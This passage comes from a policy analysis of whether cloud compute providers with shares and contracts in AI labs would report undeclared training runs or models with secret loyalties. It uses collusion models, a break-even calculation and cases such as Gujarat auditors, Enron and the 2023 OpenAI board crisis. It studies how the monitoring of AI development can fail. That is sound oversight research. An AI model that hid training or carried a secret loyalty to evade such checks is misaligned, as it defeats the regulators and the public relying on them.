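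A provider with such access may know more about a lab's training than workload records show. For example, an engineer working alongside the lab's researchers might learn what a job was for. This could make the provider a better check on the lab. But if a breach came to light, it would also be harder to believe that nobody at the provider could have known.

These rights may not show the provider everything the lab trains. A licence to use a model does not oblige the lab to disclose every training run, and an engineer working to make a model run faster may never see a small fine-tuning job. Under the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft's rights covered OpenAI's confidential research methods, including models meant only for internal use. The April 2026 announcement refers only to models and products.

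### How much the provider depends on the lab

A contract of the same size can be a small part of one provider's business and nearly all of another's. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) divides Anthropic's commitment to each supplier by the length of the contract and compares the result with the supplier's total revenue. The $121.3 billion commitment to Google comes to about $16.5 billion a year, which is 4.1% of the revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The share is 2.1% for Microsoft and 1.5% for Amazon.

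Anthropic accounts for a far larger share of revenue at some other suppliers. Akamai, a cloud and network company, expects $11.6 billion from Anthropic over seven years, or 39% of its revenue each year. The figure for Broadcom is also 39%, so even a large company can depend heavily on one customer. For Nscale, a young data-centre company, the figure is about 23 times its present revenue. If Anthropic left, Nscale would lose most of its expected business.

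The low percentages for the three big cloud companies need some care because they assume that payments are spread evenly and count only the minimum, though Anthropic may spend more. They also compare each contract with the company's total sales. Most of Amazon's sales come from retail, and Amazon (2026) reported that its cloud division, AWS, accounted for $128.7 billion of its $716.9 billion in sales in 2025. Anthropic's minimum of $11 billion a year is 1.5% of Amazon's total sales but 8.5% of AWS's. By the third quarter of 2026, AWS's sales had grown to an annual rate of $184 billion, which lowers the share to about 6%.

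Future orders are another measure. AWS had a backlog of $578 billion in signed contracts, according to 鲍, in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. Anthropic's $110 billion minimum equals 19% of that.

Microsoft depends much more on OpenAI than on Anthropic. OpenAI brought it $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of its revenue, as Bishop reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (2026). That was more than Microsoft earned from either Xbox or search and advertising. OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's backlog of commercial contracts at the end of 2025, according to StatementDog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of Microsoft's call with investors. Microsoft put the whole backlog at $627 billion three months later.

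None of these percentages includes the value of the provider's shares in the lab, which can be much larger than the bills. On 30 September 2026, Amazon valued its Anthropic holdings at $238.7 billion, with $146.2 billion in notes and $92.5 billion in shares. The total was a third of Amazon's 2025 revenue and more than twice Anthropic's ten-year minimum. At the offering price, the holdings were worth about $289 billion.

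Changes in these values greatly affect reported profits. Fortune found that $16.8 billion in gains on Anthropic made up more than half of Amazon's pre-tax income in the first quarter of 2026. Nearly half of Alphabet's $62.6 billion profit in the same quarter came from revaluing its stakes in private companies, mainly Anthropic. A fall in Anthropic's value would reverse these paper gains, but their size suggests that 1.5% and 4.1% greatly understate what Amazon and Alphabet have at stake.

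This table gives the main publicly available figures for four important pairings of provider and lab. The last row uses the minimum commitment, averaged over the length of the contract, except for OpenAI, where it uses actual revenue in one quarter.

| | Microsoft and OpenAI | Amazon and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic | Microsoft and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | About 27%, valued at $135 billion in October 2025 | 14.6%, or 23.6% if all notes convert | 13.4% | $1.0 billion bought at the offering, plus an earlier holding |
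| Votes | Not in the announcements | None on ordinary matters | None on ordinary matters | None on the shares bought at the offering |
| Loans and promised funding | $13 billion promised, $11.9 billion paid; $6.0 billion in unpaid bills | Interest-free convertible notes; up to $15 billion more as capacity arrives | About $10 billion more, subject to revenue and other conditions | No figure found |
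| Purchase commitment | $250 billion, no published end date | At least $110.0 billion to April 2036 | At least $121.3 billion to July 2033 | At least $47.2 billion to June 2033 |
| Revenue share or fees | Capped revenue share through 2030 | Fees on Claude sales through its cloud | Fees on Claude sales through its cloud | Fees on Claude sales through its cloud |
| Consultation | Board observer until 2024; still receives information | Studied by the FTC, but specific rights not attributed | Studied by the FTC, but specific rights not attributed | Not part of the FTC study |
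| Share of provider's revenue | 11% | 1.5% | 4.1% | 2.1% |

### What the public record leaves out

The sections of Anthropic's prospectus on major shareholders and related parties leave out its largest ties to compute providers. Those sections are meant to warn investors about deals between a company and people with power over it, such as directors, executives and the biggest holders of voting shares. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic, but its shares have no votes, so it does not count as a major holder for this purpose. Its $110 billion contract does not count as a related-party deal either.

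Anthropic disclosed these ties elsewhere in the prospectus. In its warnings about risk, it acknowledged that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are at once its investors, customers, distributors and competitors, and it called the resulting conflicts "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". But a regulator who relied on the usual definition of a related party, for instance to decide which providers need closer supervision, would leave out Amazon and Google. A better test would also count non-voting shares, convertible loans and large purchase commitments.

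A partner's filings do not always disclose what a lab's filings leave out. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's November prospectus with what its partners had filed during 2026 and counted 18 separate ties. Each side named the other in only four, those with Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale and SpaceX. Only Anthropic named its partner in eight cases, and only the partner named Anthropic in four. Akamai was one of those last four, so a reader of the prospectus would not have learned of its $11.6 billion contract. In the other two cases, neither company named the other in its filings. One of these was with CoreWeave, a cloud company that mentioned Anthropic only in press releases and a presentation to investors.

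Whether a provider discloses a contract depends largely on the contract's size relative to the provider, because companies generally have to disclose contracts large enough to matter to their own investors. Akamai reported its agreement because it had become material to the company. Alphabet disclosed a $20.0 billion commitment to Anthropic but identified Anthropic only as "a private company". The giant providers whose computers train the most powerful models therefore have the least reason to name their customers, which makes it harder to check on a lab.

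Even a published contract can lack the most important terms. Anthropic filed 33 exhibits with its first public prospectus, and Rijo found large parts of the commercial agreements blacked out. The redactions include chip prices, the revenue targets tied to Google's funding, and the amounts of computing capacity that trigger Amazon's funding. SEC rules let a company redact information that it treats as confidential and considers immaterial. Without the capacity amounts, an outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic is close to qualifying for another $5 billion from Amazon or is falling short.

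The valuations are also less certain than they look. Amazon valued the convertible notes at $146.2 billion on 30 September, while Anthropic valued the same notes at $130.5 billion on the same date, a difference of $15.7 billion. Some difference is normal because the companies use different methods, but neither has explained why it is this large.

Outsiders know much less about labs that have not published a prospectus. As late as June 2026, Amazon did not disclose what percentage of Anthropic it owned, so analysts had to estimate it. Fortune reported that Google's stake of roughly 14% had become public only through court documents. OpenAI still has not published a prospectus. Microsoft first disclosed its total revenue from OpenAI in its annual report for the year to June 2026, seven years after the partnership began.

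A government can demand information that investors don't receive. The FTC obtained internal documents that were not in any public filing, and its staff learned of consultation rights that the companies had not announced. But the FTC redacted many details in its published report and often attributed a term to "at least one" partnership without naming it. The documents also date from September 2024 or earlier. Since then, OpenAI and Microsoft have rewritten their agreement twice, and Anthropic has signed new financing agreements with Amazon and Google.

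## Estimating whether those ties would buy silence

A compute provider that found an undeclared training run would weigh what it would lose by reporting the run against what it might lose by keeping quiet. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1980s, usually with a regulatory agency or an auditor in the provider's place. Their models cannot predict what Amazon or Microsoft would do, but they show which quantities matter. Combined with the figures for shares and contracts, the models allow a rough estimate of how likely exposure must be before silence has a higher expected cost than reporting.

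### The price of a monitor's silence

In 1986 the economist Jean Tirole published a model of collusion with three parties. A principal wants something done, an agent does it, and a supervisor watches the agent and reports to the principal. The principal cannot watch the agent directly, so the agent may offer the supervisor a side payment to hide bad news.

For training rules, the regulator is the principal, the provider is the supervisor and the lab is the agent. Suppose the lab's leaders gain an amount G if the regulator never learns of a breach. They would pay up to G for the provider's silence. Some of that payment would be lost on the way, because a bribe carries a risk of prosecution and a favour may be worth less to the person who receives it than it costs to give. If k is the share of the payment that survives, the provider will report honestly when:

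R ≥ k × G

R is the difference between what the provider receives if it reports the breach and what it receives if it claims to have found nothing. A fine for silence can therefore raise R just as a reward for reporting does, as long as someone discovers the silence.

Tirole's 1986 paper assumed that side payments lose no value, so k was 1. Later work, including Laffont and Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988), added losses. In that paper, the principal is the US Congress, the supervisor is a regulatory agency and the agent is a monopoly. The monopoly has to spend 1 + λ dollars to give the agency a benefit worth one dollar, so k is 1 ÷ (1 + λ). If a lab had $10 billion to gain and each dollar of benefit cost it $1.25 to deliver, k would be 0.8 and the provider would need a reward of at least $8 billion. If stricter policing of side payments raised the cost to $4, k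 would fall to 0.25 and the necessary reward to $2.5 billion.

The agency in this model sometimes finds proof that the monopoly's costs are low, and sometimes finds nothing. It can hide proof but cannot invent it. If it hides proof, the monopoly earns extra profit by passing itself off as a high-cost firm. Congress can pay the agency more for proof, but that is expensive, so it also offers a less generous contract to firms that appear to have high costs, which makes the pretence less profitable. Laffont and Tirole concluded that the response to possible collusion should be to reduce the parties' stakes in it. However, the less generous contract also weakens a firm's incentive to cut costs.

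Paying for evidence also makes the supervisor's income risky, because it depends on whether there is anything to find. In Tirole's original model, a supervisor who doesn't mind risk accepts this without extra pay, and the threat of collusion doesn't harm the principal. A supervisor who cannot bear any risk would need so much extra pay that its information becomes useless to the principal. A large listed company can bear this risk much more easily than one of its engineers can.

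The lab might instead pay the provider to stop monitoring. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility to Tirole's model and finds that the principal can ignore it if monitoring is likely to produce information cheaply. For a compute provider, that condition probably holds for rules about the size of a training run, but not for rules about its purpose.

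Unlike Tirole's supervisor, some compute providers already own part of the agent. If Amazon reported a breach at Anthropic, the value of Amazon's own holdings would probably fall. Amazon would therefore have a reason to stay silent even if the lab gave it nothing, so no value would be lost in a transfer and investigators would have no payment to trace. The two companies would not even need an agreement. Without one, the provider would be acquiescing, which a law against bribery would not cover.

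### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a provider holds a stake in a lab worth E. If the provider reports a breach, the stake loses a share d of its value. If the provider stays silent and nobody finds out, it loses nothing. If its silence comes to light, which happens with probability p, the stake loses a larger share D and the government imposes a fine F. The expected cost of silence is p × (DE + F), so silence pays when:

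p < dE ÷ (DE + F)

Amazon valued its holdings in Anthropic at $238.7 billion on 30 September 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Suppose that d is 10%, D is 40% and F is $10 billion. These three numbers are invented for illustration, since no provider has ever reported a lab in this way. Nothing suggests that either company has broken a training rule.

- Reporting costs 10% of $238.7 billion, or about $23.9 billion.
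- Exposed silence costs 40% of $238.7 billion plus the $10 billion fine, or about $105.5 billion.
- The break-even probability is 23.9 ÷ 105.5, or about 23%.

A provider that cared only about this money would stay silent if it put the chance of exposure below 23%. For a small conspiracy, the chance could be well below that. In Grimes's model of leaks, 20 people who talked as rarely as the FBI's staff did would have a 4.8% chance of exposing a secret within ten years. Each of them would have to be about five times as likely to talk for that chance to reach 23%.

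The size of the stake affects the break-even probability only if there is a fine. Without one, E cancels out and the probability is d ÷ D, or 25%, whether the stake is worth $1 billion or $1 trillion, because a larger stake raises the cost of reporting and the cost of exposure in the same proportion. With a fine, a larger stake makes silence more attractive because the fine is smaller relative to the stake. A $10 billion fine lowers the break-even probability from 25% to 7% for a provider with a $10 billion stake, but only to 23% for Amazon. Because the fine is small relative to Amazon's holdings, the disagreement over what they are worth has almost no effect on the result. At Anthropic's offering price they were worth about $289 billion, and the break-even probability is still 23%.

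A provider that owns no part of the lab loses no investment value by reporting, so the lab has to offer it a side payment or threaten to take away its business. If the lab paid $1 billion and the fine was $10 billion, the provider would expect to profit from silence only if the chance of exposure was below 10%.

### Why detection matters more than fines

To lower Amazon's threshold from 23% to 5% through fines alone, a government would have to raise the fine from $10 billion to about $382 billion, or 1.6 times the value of the stake. Amazon (2026) reported operating income of $27.5 billion for the second quarter of 2026, so the fine would equal about three and a half years of operating income at that rate. No provider is likely to believe that a government would impose such a large fine.

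Raising the chance of exposure increases the expected cost of silence much more than raising the fine does. If the chance of exposure is 10%, the expected cost of silence is about $10.5 billion. Doubling the fine to $20 billion raises this to $11.5 billion. Doubling the chance of exposure instead raises it to $21.1 billion, because exposure reduces the stake's value as well as triggering the fine. Even then, silence would be slightly cheaper than reporting, which costs $23.9 billion.

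The third option is to make honest reporting less costly, as Laffont and Tirole's work suggests. If a report reduced the value of the stake by 2% instead of 10%, the threshold would fall to 4.5% with the original $10 billion fine. The loss might be that small if the regulator could stop the run and investigate without shutting down the lab's ordinary business. But treating the lab gently also gives its leaders less reason to obey the rules, unless they are penalized personally.

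The thresholds below use the same stake and the same $10 billion fine, and vary the two assumed losses.

| Fall in the stake if the provider reports | Exposed silence costs 20% of the stake | Exposed silence costs 40% | Exposed silence costs 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 4.5% | 2.4% |
| 5% | 21% | 11% | 6% |
| 10% | 41% | 23% | 12% |
| 20% | 83% | 45% | 24% |

The results range from 2.4% to 83%, so 23% is not a reliable estimate of how a real provider would behave. The result depends most on how much more the stake would lose from a cover-up that was exposed than from an honest report. If both would reduce its value by 20%, only the fine discourages silence, and the provider would report only if it thought exposure was more than 83% likely. The losses could be equal if investors cared about the breach itself and not about who had known of it. For example, a secret loyalty that made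 a lab's best model unsellable might lower the share price by a similar amount whoever found it.

The formula also assumes that all losses happen at the same time. Reporting would bring losses now, whereas exposure may come years later, and companies usually give less weight to distant losses. If exposure would come after five years and the provider discounted future losses at 10% a year, the threshold would rise from 23% to about 36%.

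The risk of damage to its wider business could push the provider toward either silence or reporting. Customers might leave a cloud company that had hidden a serious breach, which would have the same effect as a larger fine. They might also leave one that had reported a customer to the government, since confidentiality is part of what they pay for. A legal duty to report would reduce the risk of losing customers by reporting, because the provider could say it had no choice, and its competitors would have to do the same.

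### How the same ties could discourage silence

There is a good argument that a large shareholder is the company least likely to tolerate tampering with a lab's models. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic, so it would bear about that share of any fall in Anthropic's value. It also sells Claude to its cloud customers, who would be running the altered model in their businesses. A secret loyalty serves the lab's leaders at the expense of nearly everyone else, including the other shareholders.

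This argument depends on which rule the leaders break. An investor has a selfish reason to stop them from giving a model a secret loyalty. But an oversized or undeclared training run, or a skipped safety test, might give the lab a better model sooner. That would raise the value of the provider's shares in the lab, so the provider may have reason to welcome it. From workload records alone, the provider may be unable to tell which kind of violation it has found.

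An investor might also want a breach to stop without wanting the regulator to know about it. The break-even calculation includes only reporting and silence, but an investor could instead privately ask the lab's leaders to end the run. Amazon has no vote on ordinary matters, but it is a major supplier and a source of future funding, so the leaders would take its request seriously. Private pressure might well end the run, but the leaders who ordered it would stay in place, and the regulator would not learn that they had tried.

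Purchase commitments also have mixed effects. If reporting would cost the provider $10 billion in profit from the lab's business, on top of the fall in its shares, the threshold in the example rises from 23% to 32%. But a take-or-pay commitment, such as Anthropic's to Amazon, makes a threat to withdraw that business less credible, because the lab would have to keep paying.

The lab's leaders could still refuse to buy more than the minimum, or sign the next contract with another provider. They might also argue that the report itself breached confidentiality. A take-or-pay commitment is worth only as much as the lab can pay. If the report bankrupted the lab, the provider would be left with an unpaid claim and data centres built for the lab. The contract therefore gives the provider another reason to fear the lab's collapse, even though it limits how much the lab's leaders can retaliate.

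How much this matters depends on whether the provider could find other customers. When chips are scarce, a company as large as Amazon could probably resell the capacity or use it for its own models. Nscale could not easily replace a contract whose yearly value is about 23 times its current annual revenue. So a small provider that owns no shares in the lab may be under more pressure to stay silent than a large one that owns a seventh of it.

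### The executives' own interests

A few executives would decide whether their company reports, and their own gains and losses could be very different from the shareholders'.

Laffont and Tirole thought that cash bribes to regulators were possible but uncommon, and that the hope of a later job with the regulated firm was much more widespread. They also mentioned friendships and the quieter life officials have when the industry does not criticise their agency in public. They quote J. Ronald Fox, a former US assistant secretary of defence, who observed that officers who control a contractor too firmly may hurt their chances of a second career in the industry. The leaders of a successful lab could offer a provider's executives the same kinds of benefit, which would cost the lab far less than a payment to the whole company.

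Executives also feel a fall in reported profit sooner than most other losses. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon recorded $53.4 billion of pre-tax income from outside its operations, nearly twice its operating income, and most of it came from its investments in Anthropic. An executive who reported a breach might turn a record quarter into a large loss, while the consequences of staying silent might not come until after the executive had retired.

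Employees of the credit rating agency Moody's described this kind of pressure to the US inquiry into the 2007 financial crisis. They said that after the agency became a listed company, managers pushed staff to focus on revenue and market share until the staff ignored problems.

On the other hand, deterring an executive takes a far smaller loss than deterring a giant company. Suppose an executive would lose $2 million in pay by reporting a breach, but would lose $40 million in shares and future earnings if investigators later proved that the executive had hidden it. The executive would then gain from staying silent only if the chance of exposure was below 5%. For Amazon, the same threshold required a fine of $382 billion. These personal figures are also invented, but the gap would remain large even if they changed a lot.

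The obvious weakness of personal penalties is that the government has to prove what the executive knew. An executive who expects bad news can avoid asking for it, and then there may be no one to punish. A penalty for failing to look would close this gap, but the law would have to define how hard a provider must look.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how monitors respond to incentives comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996 the state has required its more polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chooses and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what would happen if plants no longer chose or paid their auditors.

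The rules already looked strict. An auditor could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, had to renew its certificate every two years, and could lose it for a false report. But the regulator hardly used the audits because it did not believe them. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Plants that disclosed what they had paid reported an average of about $480, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around $800, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

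The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a treatment group and left the other 240 under the old system. For the treatment group, they made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund at a flat rate of about $900, enough to cover a real audit and a small profit.
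- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, they paid accurate auditors more than inaccurate ones, with accuracy judged by those repeat readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, but the engineers' repeat readings showed that 59% did. The auditors reported that 73% of plants were just under the limit, where a reading would pass without looking suspiciously good, while the engineers found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

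The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still placed 39% of treatment plants just under the limit for suspended particles, compared with 14% in the repeat readings. The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the most because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

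Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants in the treatment group. The improvement therefore came from the same auditors telling the truth more often when lying no longer helped them keep a client, not from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. This is encouraging for compute providers, because it suggests that a provider's character matters less than the arrangement it works under.

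The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much each contributed. Two comparisons offer some clues, though neither was randomised. Reported pollution at treatment plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay began to depend on accuracy. Under the old system, auditors who had recently had a reading repeated also became more accurate.

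Duflo and colleagues thought that the parts of the reform depended on each other. Without repeat readings, a plant could pay its well-paid auditor on the side. With repeat readings but no random assignment, auditors would still profit from a reputation for leniency. Duflo and colleagues also cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires by Di Tella and Schargrodsky, in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. That result and the failure of Gujarat's old rules both fit the lesson of the break-even calculation, that money does little unless someone is checking. Under the old rules, an auditor could lose its livelihood for lying but had little reason to expect that anyone would notice.

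The experiment is a much weaker guide to what would work for compute providers. Gujarat had dozens of small audit firms, and the researchers could move them between plants at will. Only a handful of companies can host a frontier lab's training, and a regulator could not randomly assign them to labs that have spent years fitting their software to particular chips. The auditors also owned no shares in the plants, so paying them centrally removed most of their financial interest, whereas Amazon would keep its $238.7 billion of holdings even if a central fund paid it.

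Pollution is also easier to check than training. Engineers could return to the same chimney ten days later and repeat the reading. Power meters or the lab's payments could help confirm the size of a training run after it ended, but no measurement that simple exists for a secret loyalty.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, after using many partnerships to hide debts and inflate its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. As Enron came under investigation, Andersen's staff destroyed large numbers of Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing listed companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had given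 the jury faulty instructions, but by then the firm had almost ceased to exist.

The case shows the danger of relying on the break-even calculation. Enron's fees were about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion a year. On a crude comparison of one year's fees with one year's revenue, protecting Enron made sense for the firm only if the chance of disaster was below 0.6%. The firm as a whole therefore had good reason to be strict, but the partners who handled the account had more to lose from offending Enron, because it was one of the largest clients of Andersen's Houston office.

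Those partners may never have consciously weighed the odds. Duflo and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others, who argue that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Such an auditor may sincerely believe a convenient interpretation of the accounts. The engineers that some cloud companies place inside labs could become attached to the lab's success in the same way. A threat of fines does little to change the behavior of someone who sees nothing wrong.

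Compute providers differ from Andersen in ways that make their silence more likely in some respects and less likely in others. Andersen publicly vouched for Enron's accounts every year, and its whole business depended on people trusting its signature. A compute provider signs no such statement about a lab's training and earns most of its money from unrelated customers, so exposure would threaten less of its business. But Andersen owned no part of Enron, so it lacked the motive that a large shareholding gives Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

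Andersen's collapse may also make governments less willing to punish a provider severely. When Andersen closed, companies could hire another auditor, although only four very large firms remained. But hospitals, banks and government departments run their systems on the big clouds and could not move them quickly. A provider's leaders might reasonably expect a government to settle for a fine that leaves the company standing.

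Companies still choose and pay their own auditors, despite the reforms that followed. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a body to inspect and fine the auditors of listed companies, and restricted the other services those auditors could sell to the companies they audited. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former chairmen of the SEC supported a rule forcing companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt it.

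### Credit ratings paid for by the borrower

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors once paid for these ratings, but today the borrower usually does. Since borrowers want high ratings and can switch agencies, an agency that is too strict may lose customers. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) describes a widespread concern that fear of neither penalties nor a lost reputation is enough to keep an agency honest.

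Moody's began charging borrowers instead of investors in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974, so comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in the years between can test whether it matters who pays. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, found that S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors were still paying S&P. After S&P switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, either because S&P could expect higher fees or because the borrower was less creditworthy.

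The higher ratings are not necessarily wrong, though the pattern looks like bias. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) studied the same switches and found that agencies paid by borrowers became better and faster at predicting defaults than agencies paid by investors. It interprets the higher ratings as a sign of better information. This is a serious objection to using the 1974 result as proof that payment corrupts. A borrower that pays for a rating may share more information with the agency, just as a lab may let a close partner see more of its work.

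Two other studies, both cited by Duflo and colleagues, point more clearly to bias. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that borrowers paid and an agency that investors paid. The gap was wider where the borrower-paid agency probably had more business to lose. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied a single agency's ratings of complex debt securities. The agency's internal monitoring team was more accurate than the team that dealt with customers, and the differences between them predicted later downgrades, so the agency had better information than it gave to investors. The same could happen at a cloud company if its engineers noticed an undeclared run and its sales staff decided what to do about it.

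Changing who pays would not remove every conflict. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports that when investors pay for ratings, the ratings tend to favour the investments they already hold. The bias was smaller where the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could presumably spot a bad rating. A provider that owns shares in a lab is in some ways more like the paying investors than a rating agency, because it would gain directly from good news about the lab it is supposed to watch.

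Unlike workload records, bond ratings can eventually be checked, because anyone can compare a rating with whether the bond defaulted. Researchers could study bias in ratings only because the agencies published thousands of them. A provider publishes nothing about its customers' training runs, and if it keeps quiet about one, later events may never reveal the omission. Rating agencies have shaded their judgements even though the public could check them, so a provider whose records are private would face less pressure to be honest and would be much harder to catch.

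## Checking whether the same people lead both companies

A few executives would decide whether a compute provider reports a lab, so their ties to the lab's leaders matter as much as the companies' finances. Some providers and labs have the same leader. Others have separate leaders, who may be allies or openly dislike each other, and some of these companies share a director. The closer the tie, the fewer people have to agree for both companies to stay silent.

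### One leader for both companies

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, now owns both a frontier lab and the data centres where that lab trains its models. SpaceX had acquired xAI, the maker of Grok, by May 2026, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*. *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk dissolved xAI into SpaceX that month. SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), named the company's own Colossus II data centre as the training site for the next model, Grok 5.

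When a lab rents chips from a separate company, the planners who assign the chips and the chief executive who can refuse to supply them do not work for the lab. At SpaceX, Musk is that chief executive and the planners work for him. An engineer who objected to a training run could appeal to Musk and, above him, only to the board of directors. The lab also has fewer senior people who could object. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* notes that all 11 of Musk's xAI co-founders left within a year.

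SpaceX does have one commercial reason to keep track of its chips. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company earns more than half its revenue from these rentals, and that Musk has warned engineers they could be fired for wasting chips. Anthropic first agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 chips, or roughly $5.27 per chip-hour. At that price, the run of 10^26 operations in the earlier example would cost SpaceX about $366 million in lost rent, and a run 1% of that size would cost $3.7 million. Finance staff might well ask about the larger sum, but Musk could tell them to stop.

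Google is a less extreme case. The head of Google DeepMind does not run Google's data centres, so he would need another division's help to hide a large job. But the same chief executive oversees both divisions and could order that help. Amazon and Microsoft are in the same position when they train their own models. In all these cases, no separate provider keeps workload records, so the remaining outside evidence comes from sources such as electricity meters.

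Other labs have moved only partway towards this arrangement. In January 2025, OpenAI announced Stargate, a venture to build data centres in which SoftBank would handle the financing and OpenAI the operations. OpenAI has also added outside suppliers. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that it had relied on a single compute provider three years earlier and now worked with several.

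Anthropic still gets most of its computing from outside clouds. *Anthropic’s $750 Billion Compute Bill, SpaceX’s AI Profit* (Parekh, 2026) breaks down an early draft of the company's prospectus, in which more than $160 billion of a possible $750 billion compute bill was for TPUs, chips designed by Google and supplied through Broadcom. If Anthropic runs those machines itself, it will also keep the workload records. The building's owner would know how much power the chips drew, but probably not which jobs they ran.

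### The November 2023 dispute at OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI have separate leaders, but in November 2023 Microsoft's leaders helped Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, get his job back after the board removed him. Much of the evidence comes from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft, which went to trial in spring 2026.

Altman was already in close touch with Microsoft. During investment talks in February 2021, he told its executives that his preference was "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can", according to court exhibits that the technology news site GeekWire reviewed. Two of OpenAI's directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, learned from social media that the company had launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Within two months, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was texting Altman about when to start charging for it. Altman said the board had discussed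 building a chat product for months, though he probably had not emailed it about that release.

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board dismissed Altman by a vote of 4–0, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It had relied partly on a report by one of its members, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, who accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", as Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported from the trial. Nadella heard the news only 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, resigned that day, and many employees told him and Altman that they would leave too.

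By Saturday evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could take in Altman and his colleagues. Nadella texted Altman the plan, and on Sunday night he announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of the team. Microsoft estimated that absorbing OpenAI's staff would cost about $25 billion, including compensation for the shares they would give up. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit unless Altman returned. Toner said a lawyer for OpenAI had pressed her to reverse the decision, according to Fortune (2023).

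On Tuesday, Altman asked Nadella and other Microsoft executives what they thought of possible new directors. Nadella opposed Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. GeekWire reported that he testified he objected because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the economist Larry Summers "too risky", but Summers joined the board. That night OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

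Microsoft weakened the OpenAI board's oversight without having to hide anything. A board can discipline a chief executive only if the company can survive losing them. OpenAI's researchers could have resigned without Microsoft's help, but to continue the same work they would have needed an employer with many chips. Microsoft offered to hire them, which made their threat to leave much more credible. In a deposition that Piedmont Exedra covered, McCauley said she had understood OpenAI to be "structured to resist pressure from investors". That structure gave the directors the votes to remove Altman, but it didn't stop the staff from leaving with him.

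Microsoft's offer may not have decided the outcome. On Friday, before Microsoft had proposed anything, employees were already promising to resign, and they might have forced the board to back down without it. Sutskever testified that he changed his vote because he feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI. A rival lab could also have hired many of the staff.

Nadella gave an innocent explanation in court. He said Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, had received no proper warning, and could not get a clear reason from the directors. According to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*, he wanted to reassure customers that their services would continue, and to stop Altman and Brockman from joining a competitor or starting a new company. He also testified that Altman had started the discussion about directors and that the board could have ignored Microsoft's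 views.

This explanation is plausible, because any large investor would worry if a company it depended on seemed about to lose most of its staff. Toner herself said that the dismissal concerned trust, not AI safety. *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) reproduces an email from that Sunday in which Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told colleagues that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss". This supports the idea that Microsoft saw the dismissal as a personal quarrel.

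Musk accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI's leaders betray the organisation's charitable purpose, but the court never decided whether Microsoft had acted improperly. The jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, so it did not reach that question, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains. Musk's lawyers also selected many of the now-public documents to support his case.

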